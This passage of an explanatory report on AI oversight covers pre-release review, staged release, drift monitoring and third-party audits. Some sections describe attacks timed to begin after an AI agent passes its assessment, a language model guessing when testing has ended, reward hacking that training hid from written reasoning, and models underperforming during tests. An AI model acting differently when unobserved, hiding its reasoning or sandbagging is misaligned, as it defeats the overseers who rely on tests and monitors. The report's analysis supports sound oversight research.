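Henry and colleagues found this pattern broadly consistent with how governments regulate aircraft and drugs, but a handful of industries is weak support for a theory. The model also assumes that test results are public, that the regulator can commit to its thresholds in advance, and that harm builds up steadily until withdrawal stops it. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that harm from a single event is done before anyone can respond. The main model fits an AI system that slightly misprices loans fairly well, but not one that helps someone release a pathogen.

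### Starting with a limited release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, added disagreement about the risk. In their model, the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its system could do, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise it allows only a sandbox, meaning a trial with a limited number of users. It caps the trial at a size that balances the information gained against the harm expected during the trial. Based on the results, the regulator then either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

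Making developers pay for the harm they cause would work as well as a check before release if everyone agreed about the risk and developers could pay in full. But a developer who sees less risk than the regulator does will also expect to pay less. Suppose a system is worth $5 million to its developer, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it will cause $100 million of harm. If the developer puts the chance at 1%, it expects to pay $1 million and releases the system, although the regulator expects $10 million of harm.

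With a tax charged in advance, the problem is instead that the developer can lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is. The developer bears some of the harm itself and already allows for that, so the more harm it expects, the lower the correct tax. A cap on the number of users avoids both problems because it applies whatever the developer believes.

The case for the cap partly follows from how the model measures welfare. Guerreiro and colleagues use society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so the measure leaves out a developer's optimism even when it is justified. They also assume that the regulator acts on the trial results without yielding to industry pressure, and that withdrawal fully reverses a release. If release is irreversible, the model's solution no longer includes a sandbox. The regulator then decides entirely before release, allowing systems whose expected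 benefits exceed their expected harm and forbidding the rest.

Even in the reversible case, the regulator can refuse full release at both stages, though the policy replaces laboratory evidence with evidence from use. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of the limited trial they have in mind. It shows that a developer may limit a release without a regulator's cap, but a voluntary trial leaves the decision to expand with the developer, whom Guerreiro and colleagues assume to be too optimistic.

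### A rule for deciding

Suppose a company will monitor its system after release in any case, and a regulator must decide whether to review the system first. The system has a serious defect with probability p. A defective system causes harm h each day until someone withdraws it after T days, where T depends on how quickly monitoring reveals the defect and someone responds. It also causes irreversible harm I. Without review, the expected harm is p·(hT + I).

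Review catches a share s of serious defects, so on average it prevents harm of p·s·(hT + I). It also delays release by D days. If the system is sound, which has probability 1 − p, the delay costs society a benefit b each day, for an expected loss of (1 − p)·b·D. Conducting the review costs a further c. Review is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds these two costs:

**p·s·(hT + I) > (1 − p)·b·D + c**

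In an invented example, a system has a 10% chance of a serious defect. A review catches half of such defects, takes 60 days and costs $500,000. A defective system does $50,000 of harm a day for 90 days, and a sound one provides $100,000 of benefit a day.

If there is no irreversible harm, review prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × $4.5 million, or $225,000 of harm on average. The delay costs 0.9 × $100,000 × 60, or $5.4 million, and the review itself costs another $500,000, for a total of $5.9 million. Monitoring alone is therefore much the better choice. Review is worth its cost only if hT + I exceeds $5.9 million ÷ (0.1 × 0.5), or $118 million. Since hT is $4.5 million, the irreversible harm must exceed $113.5 million. If each death counts as a loss of $13 million, roughly the value that US transport officials use, nine deaths would be enough.

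The threshold is sensitive to the figures, as the table shows. Each row changes one feature of the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Review wins if irreversible harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | $113.5 million |
| Review takes 10 days instead of 60 | $23.5 million |
| Review catches 90% of serious defects instead of 50% | $61.1 million |
| The chance of a serious defect is 1% instead of 10% | $1.28 billion |
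| Review wrongly rejects 5% of sound systems, each of which would have run for three years | $212 million |

In this example, speeding up review lowers the threshold more than making it more accurate, because delay causes most of the loss from review. The case for review is also stronger when a defective system takes a long time to withdraw. Even with no irreversible harm, review would be the better choice if a defect went uncorrected for more than 2,360 days, about six and a half years. A defect in a fraud detector is unlikely to last that long, because its mistakes soon produce complaints, but a defect in a model that approves 30-year mortgages could.

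The rule compares only full release with review, so it leaves out the option of a sandbox. Suppose irreversible harm is $200 million and the developer could first run a 90-day sandbox trial with 2% of users. Suppose also, generously, that the trial reveals every serious defect. The table gives the expected cost of each policy, including harm, lost benefits and the cost of review.

| Policy | Irreversible harm rises with the number of users | A single user could cause all of it |
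|---|---|---|
| Full release with monitoring | $20.5 million | $20.5 million |
| Review, then full release with monitoring | $16.1 million | $16.1 million |
| Trial with 2% of users, then full release or withdrawal | $8.3 million | $27.9 million |

A trial with a limited number of users is the best option when harm depends on how many people use the system, as with a model that reads medical scans. It is the worst option when a single user could do all the damage, because the limit then delays the benefits without reducing the irreversible harm. A model that could help design a biological weapon might be such a case, though selecting the trial's users carefully would lower the risk.

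### What the rule leaves out

Companies that apply the rule separately will miss the cost of correlated failure. Suppose 20 banks are considering the same fraud detector, and a defect would cause each of them $20 million of irreversible harm. With the other figures from the original example, every bank should skip review. But if all 20 detectors failed in the same week, payments might stall, causing another $2 billion of losses across the economy. That adds $100 million per bank, for a total of $120 million each, which makes review worthwhile. A single bank has little reason to count those extra losses, since they fall mostly on other people.

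Another difficulty is that nobody knows p, the chance of a defect, for a new system. If irreversible harm is $50 million and the other figures stay the same, review is worthwhile when p exceeds about 20%. A developer who puts p at 5% and a regulator who puts it at 25% will reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about everything else. They can use the rule to see how much their disagreement matters, but not to settle it.

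Averaging the plausible values for p is reasonable for a single decision but ignores the value of learning. Ottaviani and Wickelgren found that wider uncertainty strengthens the case for allowing an activity and reassessing it later, because the regulator can keep it if the news is good and undo it if not. This argument weakens as the activity becomes harder to undo, and it fails when the harm is irreversible.

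The choice of policy may also change p. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) modelled a regulator who can act only once a product is on the market. They found that the rules that make this regulator act efficiently give the firm no reason to investigate harms beforehand. When the expected harm is modest, for example, a firm that finds and reveals a problem pays a fine, while one that never looks can keep selling if the regulator finds nothing. Dropping review could therefore make defects more common. They were considering products that are hard to modify, such as asbestos and lead paint. The effect may be weaker for software, because a developer who finds a fault early can often fix it.

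Finally, the rule assumes that somebody will withdraw a defective system. Henry and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration rarely uses its power to ground aircraft. It grounded the DC-10 in 1979 after a crash in Chicago killed more than 270 people, and the US government grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 only after a second fatal crash. Regulators may lack the proof they need to act sooner. Figueroa and colleagues assume that a ban without proof of harm has only a limited chance of surviving political and legal challenges.

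Companies can also make withdrawal more disruptive. Regulators approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, and Facebook later began to integrate the two services. Ottaviani and Wickelgren cite the simultaneous outage of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in October 2021 as a sign of this integration, which they argue would make a break-up more costly. AI can create the same problem even when no company intends it. A hospital that has stopped training staff to do a task by hand cannot easily switch off the system that now does it.

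In the original example, if nobody used the power to withdraw the defective system and it ran for five years, its daily harm would total $91.25 million. Review would then be worthwhile if irreversible harm exceeded $26.75 million, less than a quarter of the original threshold. If officials were equally likely to withdraw the system after 90 days or not at all, the threshold would be about $70 million.

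## Can continuous monitoring catch a failure in time?

Continuous monitoring cannot prevent a system's first errors, so its value depends on how soon someone withdraws a faulty system. The rule in the previous section treated that time, T, as a single number, but in practice it has several parts. Errors take time to show, telling a real change from bad luck takes longer, and then someone has to decide to stop the system.

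Suppose a bank's credit model begins approving people who won't repay, at a cost of $50,000 a day. It takes 90 days of missed payments for the bank to learn that a loan has gone bad. Its statistical test needs another 36 days of results to raise an alarm, and a committee takes 14 days to suspend the model. T is then 140 days and the harm is $7 million. The bank loses $4.5 million of that before it has any evidence of a problem, so a test that raised the alarm at the first evidence would save only $1.8 million.

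### From a signal to a shutdown

Monitoring starts with a signal, something about the system that staff can measure. The most useful signal is whether the system was right, but Vadlamani and colleagues note that the true answers may arrive late or not at all. Operators therefore often rely on substitutes, such as the mix of loan applicants or the share of scans that a model marks as abnormal. Where people work alongside the AI, their disagreements with it are another signal, but this is lost if the AI works alone. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that autonomous software has passed as normal.

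The signal has to be compared with a baseline, a record of what is normal. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of baseline at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. For the number of times an algorithm runs each week, the baseline is counts from before the current year. For patients' characteristics and scanner settings, it is the data on which the algorithm was developed. More recent data reflect current practice better but may already contain the fault. If the baseline moves forward every month, a slow decline may never trigger an alarm.

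*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends setting the monitoring threshold in advance, at a level that matters clinically. Otherwise, managers who depend on the system can explain away each bad result. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, so that a modest change leads to an investigation and a dangerous one to a temporary suspension.

An alarm is useful only if somebody responds to it. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts the more often the alerts are repeated, and people who watch monitoring dashboards may well do the same. Whoever responds also needs the authority to stop the system. According to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, many institutions use AI without a sustainable monitoring framework, and each needs a named owner and rules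 for stopping. Where losses build up in seconds, a person is too slow, so the stop has to be automatic, as with the limits on trading systems.

Stopping an AI system is easier when staff can still do the work another way. A Mayo algorithm that outlines blood vessels in the head and neck often produced no output. Specialists then drew the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. The hospital could tolerate the delay only because it still employed people who knew how to draw them.

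### Measuring a change in the inputs

Banks often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides cases into bands and compares the share in each band now with its share at the baseline:

**PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)**

Here eᵢ is the baseline share in band i, aᵢ is the current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares have not changed and grows as the current shares move further from the baseline. The table shows the calculation for an invented lender whose applicants' credit scores have fallen.

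| Credit score band | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Highest | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.139 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little has changed and one above 0.25 means a major shift. A PSI of 0.139 falls between the two, so the lender should investigate but needn't suspend the model.

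The rule of thumb does not adjust for the number of cases. With ten bands and 100 new applicants, the index would average about 0.09 by chance even if the population had not changed. With 10,000 applicants it would average about 0.001.

A more serious weakness is that the index measures who is applying, not how accurate the model's predictions about them are. If a large local employer closes, the applicants' credit scores may look the same for months while far more of them default. An advertising campaign could change the mix of applicants and raise the index while the model's predictions remain accurate. A PSI alarm is therefore a reason to check outcomes, which still need checking when the index is low.

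### Detecting a rise in errors

If staff can count errors directly, they can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up evidence over time, so several slightly bad weeks can raise an alarm even if none of them would do so alone. The update rule is:

**Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)**

The number of errors this week is xₜ, and k is an allowance set between the normal and unacceptable levels. The alarm sounds when the running total S reaches a threshold h. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of good weeks can't hide a later problem.

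Suppose radiologists re-read 500 scans a week that an AI system classified as normal, and usually find two missed diagnoses. The hospital wants to detect a rise to four, so it sets k at 3 and h at 5.

| Week | Missed diagnoses | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 (alarm) |

A simpler rule might raise an alarm only when a single week has at least seven misses, which would have produced no alarm here. If misses occur independently, both rules rarely give false alarms, about once every 3.6 years for the CUSUM and once every 4.2 years for the simpler rule. But after a real doubling, the CUSUM takes about five weeks on average to raise an alarm, while the simpler rule takes about nine.

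Faster detection means more false alarms. Lowering the threshold h from 5 to 3 cuts the CUSUM's average delay from 5.2 weeks to 3.3, but false alarms then come about every 37 weeks instead of every 188. That may be worthwhile for one system, but a hospital with 100 such charts would get a false alarm roughly every two weeks even with h at 5, and about every two and a half days with h at 3.

As h rises, the delay grows roughly in proportion, but false alarms become exponentially rarer. A large reduction in false alarms therefore adds a fairly small delay when many cases are checked. The added delay is much longer when few are checked. For example, radiologists who re-read 50 scans a week instead of 500 would need about ten times as long to collect the same evidence.

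### What a clean record can prove

Staff may also want to know how safe a system is when they have seen no failures. If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

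Small tests therefore allow for alarmingly high failure rates. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, ran 20 trials of AI agents doing banking tasks, with no attack under way, and saw no security violations. The upper limit was still 16.8%, or one failure in six. (The simple formula gives 15%; Singh's figure matches a stricter 97.5% bound.)

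Monitoring has an advantage over testing here because a busy system can handle three million cases in months. But the bound holds only if someone would have noticed any failure in those cases and if future cases resemble past ones. It also assumes that the cases are independent. A hospital learns much less from a thousand near-identical scans from one machine than from a thousand scans from many machines.

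### What hospitals have found

Drift appears to be common. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who found that performance declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of models and datasets they examined. The paper warns that this figure does not estimate the share of deployed tools that will deteriorate. Field studies in hospitals give a better idea of what monitoring catches.

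The Mayo team has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into clinical practice, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Software sends daily alerts about technical failures, staff check trends each week, and a committee requires a review of every algorithm each year. During the weekly checks, staff found that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, somebody had changed the label on a series of MRI scans, so the hospital's software no longer sent them to the algorithm. In the other, a change in technical architecture had cut off the images. Staff repaired the first algorithm and retired the second because an alternative was available.

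These cases show that simple counts can catch a complete stoppage within about a week. But they would still count an algorithm that outlines the wrong part of an organ as a successful run. Cook and colleagues rely on people to notice such errors, through user reports and, for three algorithms, comparisons with outlines that specialists have corrected.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried to detect subtler changes without knowing the correct diagnoses. They used 1,462 existing X-rays to simulate deploying two commercial chest X-ray systems at two hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service. For each abnormality, such as a mass in the chest, they used a CUSUM chart to detect whether the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. They used simulations to set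 the alarm limits so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The charts signalled drift for three abnormalities in one system and one in the other. Some of these may be false alarms, because the team ran many charts and did not adjust for their number. For example, forty charts that each had a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce two on average. Nobody had introduced a known fault, so the study cannot show how often the charts detect faults or how long they typically take. The team also did not test how staff would respond to an alarm. Some of its members work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

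The platform kept its raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second trust's data after that, so they lost the records they needed to check for drift there. A hospital with the same setting would delete its monitoring data before it could compare them with outcomes that take 90 days to appear.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses such a model to direct care and measure quality. It estimates each patient's risk of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the original formula to 27.8 million annual records from 7.2 million veterans. Among patients the model placed in the riskiest tenth, the share who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3% for 2016 scores to 15.7% for 2019 scores and 14.3% for 2020 scores. The overall decline corresponded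 to 18,288 more false positives. The team found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Only about a third of the decline came between 2019 and 2020, the period the team used to isolate the early effects of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The choice of signal mattered greatly. Overall accuracy was 89.9% at both the start and the end, so someone tracking only accuracy would have noticed nothing.

The figures also suggest that the model itself had barely deteriorated. The share of patients who died or were admitted to hospital within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the model still flagged a tenth of all patients, so a larger share of its flags had to be wrong. Even if it had kept identifying the same proportion of the patients who died or were admitted, the share of flags that were correct would have fallen from 18.3% to about 14.4%. An alarm would have been justified because the flags had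 become less reliable, but retraining might have done little about the cause.

Kolla's team began its analysis in January 2023, almost two years after the last outcomes in the data, and published it in August 2025. Staff at the agency may have noticed the change sooner, but the study shows that a change can be in an organisation's own records for years before anyone publishes a measurement of it.

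### An adversary who waits

All these methods depend on past behaviour being a guide to future behaviour, and an attacker can make sure that it isn't. Singh, a researcher at Fujitsu, considered an attacker who can interfere with an AI system, for instance by planting instructions in the data it reads, but waits until the system has passed its assessment before doing so.

Suppose that passing permits H further tasks that nobody inspects. An attack raises the chance of failure on each task from p to v, and an unattacked system has a probability c of passing. Singh proved in October 2026 that the attacker can cause, on average, at least this many extra failures:

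**H × (v − p) × c**

If a pass permits 1,000 tasks, the attack raises the failure rate from 1% to 50%, and sound systems pass 95% of the time, the attacker can cause about 466 extra failures. Because the attacker behaves perfectly throughout the assessment, making it longer or stricter reduces this number only if it also fails more sound systems.

The result guarantees extra failures only if four conditions hold. While dormant, the attacker must leave no trace that distinguishes the system from an unattacked one. The attacker must also be able to tell when the system has passed, and must keep access afterwards. The pass itself must be irrevocable.

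Singh tested the idea on AI agents working in a simulated bank. The agents passed all 48 assessments. Singh then continued each assessment twice, once with the attack and once without it. The agents committed 96 security violations in 192 tasks under attack and none in 191 tasks without it.

Keeping the pass secret gives limited protection. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and had to infer from unreliable clues whether the assessment had ended. On average, it estimated a 7% chance that the assessment was over while it was still running, and a 74% chance afterwards. Violations were 47% higher than when the clues were meaningless, but this increase is uncertain because the effect could be zero if missing results are treated more cautiously.

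Monitoring that can revoke the pass does better. In Singh's study, a monitor tracked violations after the assessment and permanently shut the agent down if they became too frequent. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

Much of the improvement came from ending the work early, after an average of 12.2 completed tasks instead of 24. Violations per completed task fell less, from 0.50 to 0.31. Nearly four violations still occurred in each run, which would be disastrous if each were a large transfer to a criminal, though tolerable if they were small errors that the bank could correct. The monitor also had a reliable record of every violation, which few real operators have.

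### When the signal degrades

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers an unusual signal to monitor. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) called this a boon for safety researchers, who can read the reasoning for signs of trouble. But as the title indicates, the written reasoning may leave out what actually produced the answer.

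Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

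Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working. But if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Even a monitor that caught every mention would have detected only 64% of shortcuts, down from 89%.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the figures may not apply to larger runs. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

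Google could measure the problem only because it could also find shortcuts by examining the solutions. An operator who relies on a single signal cannot make that comparison. In response, Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. This keeps the reasoning more useful as a signal, but Google has to tolerate some reasoning that openly describes cheating.

Signals from people can degrade too. At one of the British trusts that Luis and colleagues studied, readers agreed with the AI more often as the sessions went on. The researchers did not have the correct diagnoses, so they could not tell whether readers had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking carefully. In either case, a hospital that uses disagreement with the AI as its warning of errors would see fewer warnings.

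### Releasing a system in stages

Since some delay is unavoidable, an operator can reduce the harm by limiting how much the system does in the meantime. In a staged release, a few users get the system first, and access widens as evidence accumulates.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day at full scale, it makes a serious error in one case in 1,000, and each outcome takes 90 days to appear. If it were released at full scale, it would make 900 serious errors before anyone learned the outcome of the first case. Starting with 1% of the cases would reduce that number to nine.

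A small first stage also produces less evidence. Ninety days at 1% yields 9,000 cases. If none has a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is one in 3,000, or about three serious errors a day at full scale. A second stage at 10% would yield 90,000 cases and lower the bound to one in 30,000. But each stage takes 180 days, because the operator has to wait another 90 days for the last outcomes. Together the two stages take almost a year, and users who would benefit from a sound system have to wait for it.

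The Mayo Clinic uses a version of this process for its algorithms. Staff first check that the right images reach the algorithm and that it runs quickly enough. Radiologists who volunteer then use it in their normal work to see whether it performs as expected and meets a clinical need. If it does, the hospital usually releases it at one site before extending it to others.

AI developers also stage the release of their most capable models. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first gave the model to a select group of trusted cybersecurity specialists. This limits the initial risk of misuse, but also what Google can learn. Trusted specialists are unlikely to show how a criminal would use the model, and people using it without guardrails provide little evidence about how well the guardrails work. A 3/n bound calculated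 from this stage therefore can't be reliably applied to the general public.

Widening access in steps therefore works best when early users resemble later ones and errors are accidental. Someone who intends to misuse a system can wait for full release, just as Singh's attacker waits for a pass, so the operator has to continue monitoring after full release and keep the ability to restrict access again.

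## Do independent audits find what they look for?

The operator of an AI system usually does its own monitoring, so it chooses what to measure and decides whether an alarm matters. An audit gives part of that job to someone who did not build the system. Outsiders have less reason to overlook a fault, but they know less about the system and may depend on the company they are auditing for information and income.

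### Paperwork, systems and outcomes

An auditor can examine a company's paperwork, the system itself or the results of using it. For the hospital model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis, an auditor of paperwork would have asked whether the hospital had a validation report and a named person in charge, and the hospital could have had both. An auditor of the system would have run the model on old patient records and counted the cases it missed. An auditor of outcomes would have compared the alerts doctors received with the eventual diagnoses, and could also have checked whether anyone acted on the alerts.

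Audits of paperwork are cheap and can expose a missing safeguard, but they can't show that a safeguard works. Testing the system can show that, though only for the inputs the auditor tries. Audits of outcomes cover real use, but they come after any harm and require a reliable record of the right answers. The audits of Britain's Horizon accounting system failed because they lacked such a record.

Access limits what an auditor can conclude. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Outside researchers and users normally have black-box access, where they can submit inputs and read the outputs. Trusted third parties often have grey-box access, which adds documents and test procedures under controlled conditions. A company's staff, and sometimes regulators, have white-box access to the model's internals and training data.

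An auditor with black-box access who gets a dangerous answer has proved that the system can give one, but getting none shows only that the questions asked didn't produce one. Grey-box access lets an auditor repeat the company's own tests and check whether it left out bad results. With white-box access, an auditor can also look inside the model for signs that it is performing below its ability during tests.

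Even an auditor with full access needs a criterion for judging the system. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates regardless of race.

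Two auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same tool without either making a mistake. Suppose a tool labels people high or low risk, and in each of two groups 60% of high-risk people and 20% of low-risk people reoffend. The tool is calibrated, because each label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups. If it labels 500 of the 1,000 people in group A high risk, 200 of the 600 who never reoffend carry that label, or 33%. If it labels 200 of the 1,000 people in group B high risk, the figure is 80 out of 720, or 11%. An auditor who checks calibration could pass this tool, while one who compares how often each group's non-reoffenders are labelled high risk could fail it.

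### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer deserves. The table gives their description of each level and their estimates of its cost and feasibility as of January 2026.

| Level | Main access | What an auditor could find | What could still escape | Cost | Feasibility |
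|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Queries to the model, some internal information and a few interviews, usually over weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Samples of logs and decision records, safety documents and wider interviews, over months | Careless practice and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
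| AAL-3 (high) | All models, records and staff, over several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and short-notice visits | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible, possibly late 2027 |

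An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Both levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. These audits can therefore catch sloppiness, but a company that set out to cheat as Volkswagen did might well pass.

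AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant for readers who won't make that assumption. Their possible dates depended on large investments starting soon after January 2026. AAL-4 would need equipment that can prove what computations a company has run, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it for purposes such as verifying a US-China safety agreement. In the meantime, they recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

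They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and protects them from theft.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet compared how many faults audits at each level find. The cost figures are loose estimates. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or insure against their failures, so they have an interest in more audits. The logic for deeper access is still strong, because an auditor can't find a bad test result that the company doesn't have to show.

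### The Gujarat experiment

Access is of little use if auditors don't want to report what they see. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required highly polluting factories to submit an annual audit since 1996. Each plant in an experiment there chose and paid a private firm to do its audit.

The going price for an audit was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing them. The rules nevertheless looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off dishonest ones. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

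In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities to the new arrangements for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned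 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced checks at plants under the old system. The table combines the estimates for all the pollutants.

| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit when checked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: the plant chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
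| New: random assignment, pooled fees and checks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the checks found only 19% in that range. They also reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the checks found that 59% did.

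Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they faced the harshest penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Accurate audits might not reduce pollution if no authority acts on them.

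In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant neither chose nor paid them, so replacing bad auditors with good ones doesn't explain the result.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody checked the audits, and auditors known for leniency would still get more work if they weren't randomly assigned, even with checks. They also found some evidence, though not from a randomised comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors and plants might find ways round the new rules if the rules became permanent.

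The AI equivalent of retesting a polluted water sample is repeating a test on the same version of the same model. Many measurements of accuracy or bias can be repeated this way, so random checks could keep their auditors honest. But nobody can measure whether a model would undermine human control if it had the chance, so a second auditor could only offer another opinion.

### New York City's hiring audits

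Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the best-known law requiring audits of AI. Employers who use automated tools to hire or promote people must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though discrimination law still applies. The auditor does not have to examine whether the tool picks good workers or treats disabled applicants fairly.

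Few audits have appeared. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, so this isn't a compliance rate.

Another study, *Null Compliance* (2024), started with employers. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students examine 391 employers, of whom 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the notice to applicants that the law requires. An outsider can't tell from these figures how many employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, and an omission may therefore be lawful.

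The latest official review came from the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 and covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. A single company could account for several of these instances.

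DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the comptroller's finding that enforcement was "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the weaknesses, including inconsistent handling of complaints, few investigations that the department itself started and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the comptroller's findings as evidence of significant gaps in enforcement.

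New York's experience shows that a legal duty to commission audits can produce very few of them when employers decide whether the law applies to them and officials seldom check. It provides little evidence about whether the auditors are truthful, because nobody has repeated a sample of their calculations in the way the colleges did in Gujarat.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Frontier developers have so far admitted auditors voluntarily. The most informative examples come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several reports Anthropic has written about the risks of its own systems.

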